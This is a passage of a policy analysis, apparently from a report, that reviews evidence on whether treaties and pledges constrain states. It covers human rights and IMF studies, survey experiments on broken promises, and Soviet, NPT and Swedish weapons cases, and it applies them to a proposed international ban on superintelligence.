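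In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each state's political imprisonment, torture, disappearance and murder on a five-level scale. They also counted how many of six United Nations treaties each state had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. Like most of Hathaway's tests, theirs used ordered probit, a regression method for ranked outcomes.

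An otherwise average democracy with typical NGO links had an 18 percent chance of practicing widespread repression if it had ratified none of the six human rights treaties, and a 30 percent chance if it had ratified all of them. Among democracies that had ratified none, the chance fell from 21 percent for those with no NGO links to 14 percent for those with strong ones. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises" because governments sign for show, but the treaties help make human rights a standard that activists can use against those governments.

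There are reasons for caution about both halves of the paradox. The treaty effect shrank and lost statistical significance once the model allowed for differences between years. Ratifications and reported repression both rose over the period, so the apparent effect of treaties may partly reflect that shared trend. The NGO effect survived that check, but the count includes organizations of every kind, and a government that lets its citizens join thousands of foreign associations is probably less repressive already. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also acknowledge that they can't tell whether ratifying made repression worse or whether states where it was already worsening happened to ratify.

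### Stricter monitors and better-placed citizens

In 2014, the American political scientist Christopher Fariss offered a different explanation for the bad results. Monitors such as Amnesty International have gained better sources over the decades and now count some acts as abuse that they once would not have. A country with the same score in 1980 and 1999 may therefore have improved.

Fariss built a statistical model in which each score depends on a country's real level of respect for rights and the strictness of the monitors that year, neither of which anyone observes directly. He used records of mass killings as a fixed reference point, because researchers compile them afterwards and apply one definition throughout. He estimated that respect for rights had improved since the 1980s and that countries that ratified the Convention Against Torture had better practices. In a 2018 paper, he extended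 the positive result to other human rights treaties.

That same year, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that the mass-killing records accounted for most of the improvement Fariss had found. Mass killings have become rarer, and Fariss's model counts this as evidence that governments have improved in other ways too. But a government can stop massacring people and still torture prisoners. The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on which kind of record should be the standard.

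Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a related problem, that ratifying might attract extra scrutiny. For 15 countries, they compared the State Department's reports on torture from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after, and found no consistent growth in length or detail. This is some evidence against extra scrutiny, but it doesn't answer Fariss, because a standard that rose slowly for every country over two decades would barely show up in a comparison like this. The same difficulty could arise with AI, where a country that lets inspectors into its laboratories will soon have more known violations than one that keeps them out.

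Beth Simmons, an American scholar of international law and politics, argued in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that averages over all countries obscure where treaties work. People in stable democracies mostly have their rights already, while people under harsh dictatorships can't use a treaty because the courts obey the government and organizing is dangerous. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that had some experience of democracy but were not stable democracies. In these countries, a treaty could put an issue on the agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and give campaigners a reason to organize.

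Simmons's finding fits the theories in which officials and activists turn a promise into a constraint, but it is hard to reconcile with Hathaway's finding that the benefits faded when she looked beyond full democracies. The two studies classify countries differently, which may explain some of the conflict. If Simmons is right, a pledge on AI depends most on having somebody who can use it, such as an engineer who can take evidence of a forbidden project to an independent court.

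### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

All of these studies face selection bias, because governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join might have behaved well anyway.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 100 states are invited to sign a pledge not to build a certain kind of AI system, and that the pledge has no effect on what any of them do. Sixty of the states have little interest in the system, and 10 percent of them will build it. The other 40 want it badly, and 80 percent of them will build it.

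| Interest in the system | Signers | Signers that build | Non-signers | Non-signers that build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 50 | 5 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Strong | 10 | 8 (80%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| All states | 60 | 13 (22%) | 40 | 25 (63%) |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row will conclude that signing makes a state about 41 percentage points less likely to build. Comparing states with the same level of interest would correct the mistake, but researchers often can't observe that interest. If the signers and non-signers in the table changed places, so that mostly the eager states signed, the pledge would appear to encourage building even though it had no effect. Hathaway could not rule out that something similar explained her results.

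The best-known argument over selection is about currency. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other ordinary international transactions. In 2000, Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She reasoned that the promise raises expectations in financial markets, so a government that breaks it damages its reputation.

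von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signers had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signers in 76 percent. But much of the improvement came before anyone signed. Over roughly the last four years before signing, the share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF usually pressed members to remove their restrictions first and encouraged them to sign afterwards.

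Her statistical model tries to account for motives that nobody measured. In simplified form, it has two equations:

*inclination to sign* = measured causes of signing + *u*

*inclination to restrict* = measured causes of restricting + *e*

*u* is everything unmeasured that pushes a government toward signing, such as a sincere belief in open markets, and *e* is everything unmeasured that pushes it toward restrictions. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, they don't bias an ordinary regression. If they are negatively correlated, the governments most inclined to sign also tend to be the least inclined to restrict, and an ordinary regression attributes the effect of their preferences to the treaty. She estimated the second equation separately for signers and non-signers. The correlation was −0.53 for signers and −0.34 for non-signers, though the estimate for non-signers was too imprecise to distinguish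 from zero.

To isolate the treaty's own effect, von Stein calculated an average non-signer's chance of imposing restrictions twice, first with the non-signers' equation and then with the signers'. Signing lowered the chance by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had opened up, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She estimated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the standard method had found. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because qualifying takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply.

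Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a government may sign a treaty because it intends to comply, and then comply during a later crisis because it signed. They added that the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty, if governments changed their policies early to make sure they could comply. Von Stein had considered this explanation and doubted it, partly because governments were more likely to impose restrictions in later years than in the year they signed.

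They raised a serious technical objection to her model, which included a marker for the years after signing. That marker identifies signers perfectly by definition, and a model of this type can't produce reliable estimates with it. When they reran the model without the correction for selection, the effect for countries in the first year since their last restriction rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the gap between the two studies had to come from other choices, such as how to allow for the passage of time.

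Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each signer with a non-signer that was similar beforehand. They found matches for 42 to 47 of their 66 signers. Signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions in the year after signing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1.

That interval is very wide. Matching also works only on what researchers have measured, and they had to use stand-ins for political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. Signing probably did restrain governments at first, but how much is unclear. The matched comparison also stops a year after signing, whereas the binding hypothesis is about what happens over many years, and von Stein's estimates suggest the effect had gone by then.

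Even a treaty that only screened its signers, without constraining them, could be useful for AI. If governments had to admit inspectors to their laboratories before they could sign a taboo on superintelligence, other states could tell from the list of signers whom to trust. The Call for Control had no such requirement, so its list is much less informative.

### Evidence from treaties of all kinds

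In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic synthesis of this research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covering 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

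Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies, was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports the view that monitoring alone isn't enough to make states follow a norm.

The synthesis also found larger effects in studies that measured from signing than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligations that follow. This is probably their most encouraging result for AI declarations, which governments sign but never ratify. But selection could also produce this result, because governments may sign when they are already changing, as the IMF's members did.

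Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to do better, possibly because large ones have to weaken a text until everyone can accept it. If so, the more than eighty endorsements in New Delhi may be a sign of a weak text.

The synthesis also has limits. To compare studies of tariffs with studies of child labor, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A tiny effect in a huge sample can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. Pooling 224 studies also does not remove selection bias from the ones that had it. The synthesis did not find an effect in five policy areas, partly because there is little good research on some of them.

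### Pledges without legal force

The AI declarations are closer to summit communiqués than to treaties. The main source on whether governments keep promises of this kind is the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has tracked summit commitments for decades with its sister project on the G20. The researchers pick priority commitments from each communiqué and write guidelines for what counts as keeping each one. They then look for relevant action by each member before the next summit.

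A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts them to percentages:

*percentage* = 50 × (1 + *average score*)

The long-run averages are roughly three-quarters for the G7 and somewhat lower for the G20. These averages give credit for partial compliance, so 75% doesn't mean that governments keep three promises out of four. If half the members comply fully and the other half only partly, the average score is +0.5, which converts to 75%, although half the members haven't done what they promised.

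The difficulty of a pledge matters even more, because under this method a promise to "support dialogue" on AI counts as much as a promise to stop training a model. Almost any government can point to a conference or a grant as support for dialogue, and some of these would have gone ahead without the summit. A government that promised to halt training until inspectors approved its plans could fail outright, so diplomats could raise their governments' scores by promising less.

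George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply with most treaties because they sign the ones that require little change, and von Stein took this argument as her starting point. For the same reason, a high compliance score for an AI commitment is hard to interpret unless the researchers also estimate what the government would have done without the commitment.

### What an average can say about one new norm

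These studies are most useful for setting expectations. If all we know about a proposed security agreement is that it involves many states and has no enforcement, we should expect it to change little. Supporters of a taboo on superintelligence would have to explain why theirs would be an exception. They could reasonably point to enforcement, a small group of signers, or citizens able to use the text in court.

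We can learn much less from averages about the states that matter most. In a dataset like Hathaway's, a year of Norway's conduct counts as much as a year of China's. If 150 states kept a pledge and the two with the most capable AI developers broke it, the compliance rate would still be about 99 percent. A norm could also be valuable because it changed the decision of one of those two states, even if its average effect was almost zero.

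Comparing members with non-members can also miss effects that a treaty has on both groups. Hathaway noted that human rights treaties might have improved conduct everywhere, including in countries that never ratified them, and her method would not have detected this. A taboo is supposed to spread this way. If a pledge made building superintelligence unthinkable in signing and non-signing countries alike, comparing them would wrongly suggest that the pledge had done nothing.

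Most of these studies also measure government behavior that varies from year to year. A treaty that makes currency restrictions 24 percentage points less likely therefore counts as a success, and a country that relapses can lift its restrictions the following year. A government that built an AI system nobody could control might not be able to undo it.

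## Survey experiments on governments that break their word

It is hard to separate the effect of a promise from the preferences of the government that made it using treaty statistics. Survey experiments avoid this problem by using fictional governments. Researchers write several versions of a story in which a leader keeps or breaks a commitment, give each respondent one version at random, and compare the answers. Apart from chance, any difference in approval must come from the differences between the versions.

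Survey experiments are a direct way to look for hypocrisy costs, meaning the support, credibility or cooperation a government loses when others see it break a norm it professed. Political scientists call the domestic part of that loss an audience cost. In James Fearon's 1994 account, leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support among their own citizens, which is why foreign governments can take public threats seriously.

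### Backing out and backing in

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave 1,127 American adults a story in which one country invades another. In some versions the president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to use force and then didn't. American troops stayed at home either way, but the empty threat raised disapproval by about 16 percentage points. Disapproval increased more if the president had escalated further before backing down.

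Most people who disapproved were worried about their country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself. This makes the result hard to apply to AI, because a government that promises not to build something and then builds it may look untrustworthy, but it doesn't look weak.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested a closer match, a president who promises restraint and then acts, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They surveyed 2,226 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the scenarios, the president either threatened to send troops or said the country would stay out, and then either sent them or didn't. Some respondents whose president changed course also read that the president had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with the change.

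| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Will send troops | Did not send them | 29% | 65% |
| Will send troops | Sent them | 53% | Not tested |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Governments that broke a promise of restraint scored 12 points lower than those that sent troops after threatening to (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 19). When the government cited new information, the gap shrank to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

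Levy and colleagues suspect that respondents took the promise to stay out to mean "at this time," since it came without conditions. Respondents who read no explanation were also 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new if the president went in than if the president backed out. A ban that specified what it forbade, and for how long, would leave less room for such charitable interpretations.

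The 12-point penalty may not be reliable, so it would be unwise to count on voters to punish a broken promise of restraint. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021. Empty threats still reduced support, but a president who broke a promise to stay out had no less support than a consistent one. Attitudes may have changed in the seven years between the experiments, or the original result may have been partly luck.

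### What counts as a good excuse

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz introduced the new-information excuse in their 2012 article *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*. Their American respondents punished an unexplained retreat by about 22 points. When the president cited new information, approval was 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for a president who had never made a threat. That 6-point gap was not statistically significant, so the excuse probably removed the penalty but did not make the president more popular than if he had never made the threat.

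Their explanation was that people judge competence, and see a change of course as sound judgment if there is a good reason for it and as a blunder if there is none. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a political science blog post about its author's research with Nicholas Sambanis, likewise argues that people judge leaders more on competence than on how they manage the nation's reputation, and that earlier work overestimated audience costs. Such justifications seem to work across party lines. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), supporters of both American parties punished backing down but accepted the justification that it was in America's interest. Any government that started a superintelligence program would offer a similar justification about its own country's interest.

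The experiment by Levy and colleagues gave these excuses an easy test, though. Its story stated as fact that the president had received the information and that the experts agreed. No opposition leader in the story called this a lie, and no official leaked a memo contradicting it.

### Do people mind the broken promise or the policy?

Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, pointed out a flaw in the standard experiment. Respondents who don't care about consistency may still disapprove of a president who backs down. Hawks may disapprove because they wanted military action, and doves because they disliked the threat.

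To separate the two, Chaudoin surveyed Americans in May and June 2012 about a leader's decision on trade barriers. Respondents read an argument for the barriers and a randomly chosen argument against them. For some, the argument against was that the barriers broke earlier international agreements. Across the whole sample, learning about the broken agreements clearly lowered approval. But the drop came from people who had no opinion on trade. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted much less.

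In a follow-up survey, the possibility of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law affected opinion more than inconsistency did. Breaking a treaty that bans superintelligence should therefore lose a government more public support than breaking a summit declaration, which has no legal force and usually doesn't provide for retaliation.

If Chaudoin's main result carries over, a broken AI pledge would mostly affect people who hadn't made up their minds about a ban. Committed supporters of a ban would oppose the program with or without a pledge, and enthusiasts for superintelligence would welcome it. A pledge could still be useful, because a government's endorsement might persuade people to support the ban. The experiment couldn't detect such an effect because it took people's existing opinions as given.

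### Shaming a government that does part of what it promised

The 2015 Paris climate agreement lets each country set its own target and has no sanctions for missing it, so it relies largely on criticism. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports four experiments testing whether criticism from abroad changes opinion at home.

In the main experiment, 2,884 American adults read that their government had pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Depending on the version they read, the government then passed laws that would cut emissions by 25 percent, by 5 percent, or not at all. Half also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

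| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, a government that did everything it had promised received only 9 points more approval than one that did a fifth of it. This is good evidence for the cover hypothesis, at least where nobody complains. When foreign countries criticized the government only if it fell short, the gap grew to about 30 points, so with criticism the same pledge could bind the government instead of giving it cover.

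Apologizing and promising to do more cut the government's loss of support from 22 points to 8, while telling foreigners to stop meddling cut it only to 16. Tingley and Tomz note that nobody knows how long the public would keep accepting apologies if nothing changed. Whether the critics were allies made little difference, and shaming reduced support by 13 to 19 points in every combination the researchers tested. Democrats reacted more strongly than Republicans (24 points versus 15).

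This fits the existing AI pledges fairly well, because a government can easily test only some models or report only some incidents. It fits a ban less well, because building a forbidden system is worse than doing nothing, and by then shaming may add little to existing disapproval. All the respondents read about a government that had made the pledge, so the 17 percent figure can't show whether people disliked the broken promise or just wanted action on the climate.

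### Why people dislike hypocrites

Psychologists have asked why hypocrisy bothers people. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), proposed that hypocrites send a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating leads others to believe that they don't cheat, and so gains a good reputation they haven't earned. The paper offered this as an alternative to the more obvious answers, which are that hypocrites are inconsistent, weak-willed, or knowingly doing wrong.

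The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes an online study with 619 participants that used four short scenarios about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemning an act was a more convincing sign of virtue than claiming not to do it. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own conduct.

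The strongest evidence for the theory comes from "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Jillian Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. This suggests that inconsistency isn't why people dislike hypocrites.

These studies were about individuals, and people may judge governments differently from classmates. If they judge both the same way, a government would look worst if it condemned other countries' superintelligence programs while secretly running its own. A government that said "we think this is dangerous, and we will build it if our rivals do" would be much less open to the charge of hypocrisy, but it would also reassure its rivals much less.

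### Accusing the accuser

*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (2023) argues that people tend to point out inconsistency in others when they want to reject an unwelcome message. Someone who opposes limits on AI might therefore cite a government's secret laboratory as a reason to drop the limits rather than to close the laboratory.

In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin had Americans read about the United States criticizing another country, which replied by citing American misdeeds. The reply reduced support for the criticism and for sanctions. It worked best when the misdeeds were recent and similar to the conduct being criticized. Which country replied hardly mattered, and rebuttals by the American government did little to restore support.

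So hypocrisy may damage the norm as well as the hypocrite. A state that breaks a ban on superintelligence may find it harder to rally its own voters against the next state that breaks it. However, this evidence comes from Americans judging American policy, and there are fewer experiments on how people react to another country's hypocrisy.

### How many people want superintelligence stopped

In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, had the polling firm YouGov ask Americans whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligent AI. Sixty-three percent agreed, 16 percent disagreed and 21 percent didn't know. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, and 60 percent favored outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, polled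 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

The last figure combines people who would accept superintelligence on certain conditions with people who would never accept it, so it can't be read as support for a permanent ban. Groups that want restrictions paid for all three polls. Still, the results are similar across two countries and three wordings, and careful question-writing probably doesn't explain all of that.

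It is less clear how firmly people hold these views. In surveys through 2025, very few Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban in a poll, and none of these three questions mentioned a rival country developing advanced AI first. A 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute did, and about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But few people will reject an option described as careful. All of these polls predate the public warnings of September 2026, which may have strengthened opinions.

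### From survey answers to government decisions

Critics usually object that these experiments use hypothetical scenarios. This may be less serious than it sounds, since Tingley and Tomz cite research which found that people respond in much the same way to hypothetical and real scenarios. A bigger worry is that respondents may pay more attention than real voters do. Tingley and Tomz's main analysis included only respondents who had answered at least 80 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, whereas many real voters would never hear that a foreign government had complained.

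Disapproval of a broken promise also may not change how people vote. Tingley and Tomz asked about a policy and concede that the effect on a politician might be smaller, because voters judge politicians on many other things. Experimenters also decide when the government in the story breaks its word, while real leaders can wait until they have a good excuse or the public is distracted. Real leaders should therefore lose less approval than the governments in the experiments.

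Nearly all the respondents were American, so the results are useful for understanding the United States but much less so for China, the other country with the most capable AI models. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examined whether shaming reduces public support in China for a government that ignores an international court. Even if it does, a Chinese leader who loses approval doesn't face a competitive national election.

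### Marland announces a program

Suppose that Marland, the imaginary country whose laboratory trained models without inspectors, endorses a ban on superintelligence. Three years later, its prime minister announces a program to build superintelligence. She says intelligence reports show that a rival has broken the ban, and that the country's leading experts agree Marland has to respond.

Most of the findings predict that the public will forgive her. Her explanation cites new information and expert agreement, the same two things that helped the president who broke a promise to stay out of a war, and it presents the decision as competent and in the national interest. She can also express regret, which worked better than defiance in the climate experiment. If Chaudoin is right, the broken promise itself will matter mainly to people without a settled opinion. If they make up 21 percent of the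 public, as in the 2023 poll, even a 22-point drop among them would reduce her overall approval by less than 5 points (0.21 × 22 = 4.6).

Punishment would come mostly from people who want the ban for its own sake. If 60 percent of Marlanders really do, she could lose far more support for pursuing the program than for breaking the promise, though some of them would probably accept the program if a rival had already started one. Allies could add pressure by shaming Marland, but in the climate experiment shaming hardly affected a government that had made no effort to comply.

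A newspaper could ruin her by discovering that Marland's program began a year before the rival's, while she was condemning other countries for racing. Her condemnation would then be the kind of false signal that people resent most. No experiment described here tests an excuse that later turns out to be false, but being caught in one would probably hurt her more than the original breach.

On the day of the announcement, though, hardly anyone outside the government could check her story. Voters would have to decide whether to believe secret intelligence about a foreign laboratory, and the experiments suggest that many would believe it. A ban could make this excuse harder to use by requiring independent inspectors to confirm a rival's breach before any other country could respond.

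## Historical cases of states that professed restraint and kept their programs

The binding hypothesis is about what governments do over years and decades, whereas survey experiments measure how people react to a broken promise within minutes. Five historical cases are long enough, or well enough documented, to test the hypothesis: the Soviet biological weapons program, the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament, Sweden's interest in a nuclear bomb, a Chinese-American pledge on hacking, and the American record of not using nuclear weapons after 1945.

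### Why these cases, and what they leave out

All five cases concern something governments thought would give them an advantage, as many now think advanced AI will. In each case, historians, defectors or commercial investigators have found out a good deal about what officials did in private. The outcomes also differ, which helps because broken promises alone couldn't show what makes a promise hold.

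Choosing cases with good private evidence creates a bias because it leaves out covert programs that stayed secret. If the Soviet Union had survived and its scientists had not left the country, historians might now describe the ban on biological weapons as a success. Known cases may therefore make pledges look more effective than they are.

Leaving out governments that kept their promises creates the opposite bias, which Philpott found in Krasner's work. The United States is a partial example of such a government. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Far fewer people know about this than about the Soviet breach, and accounts of it tend to focus on the exception, a few grams of shellfish toxin that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept and Congress learned about in 1975.

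There is no reason to think these two biases cancel out. The cases can show how pledges succeed or fail, but not how often each happens.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its depositaries, so other countries could join by filing their formal documents in Moscow. The treaty had no inspectors, but a country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

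Soviet leaders then enlarged their program. In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization and made some vaccines and medicines, but its main purpose was to bring modern genetics into weapons work. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, estimated in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation.

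Many of these people knew they were making weapons but didn't necessarily think of themselves as cheats. Alibek wrote that his superiors told him the Americans were secretly doing the same, and that he believed it until he toured the old American sites in December 1991 and found nothing of the kind. For more than fifteen years, he had believed a false version of the excuse that Marland's prime minister gave, even though he was an expert.

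The program nearly became public in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. But two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. After the Soviet Union fell, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues used that material and interviews with families to map where the victims had been. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, they showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day and that animals had died farther along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat could not have produced.

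The United States had publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980 but couldn't prove them, and some Western scientists, including Meselson at first, found the meat story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the proof when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts kept them away from some equipment. Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

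That April, Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned work that breached the convention. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but by the mid-1990s the arrangement had broken down without any foreigner entering the main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive program.

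For most of its history, the Soviet biological weapons program was covert cheating. The Soviet Union plainly meets the first three parts of the test for organized hypocrisy, but the gap between its commitments and its conduct lasted because foreigners didn't know about it. The period from Pasechnik's defection to Yeltsin's admission is closer to organized hypocrisy. Moscow remained in the treaty and kept its laboratories, and the British and American governments knew this but mostly kept quiet in public because they wanted Gorbachev to survive politically.

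On balance, the case supports the cover hypothesis, because the program grew most after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, and the treaty made a large "civilian" biology industry look innocent. The secrecy is weak evidence, since the Soviet Union had hidden its biological weapons since the 1920s. The binding hypothesis also has some support. No Soviet leader ever argued in public that the country was entitled to such weapons, and when Pasechnik revealed the program, Britain and the United States could base their demands on the treaty's clear wording. But the program shrank mainly because the state that paid for it collapsed.

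### The nuclear powers and Article VI

The second case is public. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) undertake in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article has applied to the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (later Russia) since 1970, and to France and China since they joined in 1992. As part of the same bargain, every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

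The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. The total fell sharply as the Cold War ended. By January 2026, it was about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual survey (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

But the total is misleading because it falls only when Russia and the United States dismantle retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745, and the number deployed with missiles and aircraft rose by about 100 to 4,012. Part of this increase reflects a new estimate of Russian forces, not new weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, although its new Sentinel missile is at least four years late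 and about 81 percent over its original budget. Russia is replacing its Soviet-era forces. China went from about 600 warheads to 620, and the Pentagon estimates that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021 and stopped publishing how many it has.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

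Members review the NPT about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed document. The immediate dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." According to diplomats who were there, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to a decision, so no state formally blocked it.

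The five recognized nuclear powers quarreled over almost everything else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft before it failed, Flatoff and Kimball report. An early version described disarmament as urgent, criticized the expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START. All of that was gone by the end, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft also lacked an earlier passage on keeping human control over nuclear weapons, a principle the American and Chinese presidents had both endorsed in Lima eighteen months earlier. It recommended "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The nuclear powers were willing to repeat old promises if they didn't have to make new ones, and the final draft still reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and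 2010, as the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out.

Nuclear disarmament is the clearest of the five cases of organized hypocrisy. The nuclear powers profess disarmament to the rest of the world while promising nuclear protection to their own voters and allies, and they have done so openly for decades. The commitment to disarm is indefinite, so each government can say that it is ready to talk and another is not. At the conference, the United States said it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers, and China replied that it had no interest in them. Russia and China regretted that the United States had not taken up chances to negotiate a successor to New START. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations,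 but when the Marshall Islands sued Britain over Article VI, the court dismissed the case in 2016 without ruling on that question.

Promises of disarmament also helped protect the nuclear-armed states from pressure to disarm. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons could have refused to renew it, or renewed it for a short period. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further promises of disarmament, and so gave up their best means of pressure. Some of them have since negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

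The members did much better on one of their 1995 promises, which was to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions by 1996. They met the deadline, and none of the five has openly tested a weapon since then. The ban has never formally taken effect, and the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020 and has threatened to resume testing itself. But at the 2026 conference, most members defeated American attempts to remove support for the ban from the draft. The five governments have mostly kept this promise, which named an act and a date, but have done little about the promise in the same bargain to negotiate in good faith.

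### Sweden's protection research

Sweden began looking into nuclear weapons in 1945, a few weeks after Hiroshima. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had large uranium deposits. By the mid-1950s, its senior commander was arguing openly for a bomb, and military planners had in mind about a hundred small bombs for use against an invading fleet or its ports. The state was also developing reactors that ran on Swedish uranium and could have produced plutonium for weapons.

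Sweden's governing Social Democrats were split over whether to build a nuclear bomb. Foreign Minister Östen Undén and the party's women's federation opposed it, while other leading members wanted one. Prime Minister Tage Erlander needed to keep both sides in the party. In 1958 the defense research institute proposed one program to design a weapon and another to learn how to protect the country from nuclear attack. The government refused to fund the first but funded the second, which it called protection research. A party committee then recommended postponing the decision on a bomb while expanding this research, so that Sweden would keep its freedom of action.

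Sweden's protection research had a real defensive purpose, since a country that expects nuclear attack needs to know what the weapons do. But researchers can't work that out without understanding how the weapons are built, and the historian Thomas Jonter has shown that the Swedish program covered much of what a weapon designer would need. People outside the institute could not easily have distinguished protection research from weapon design.

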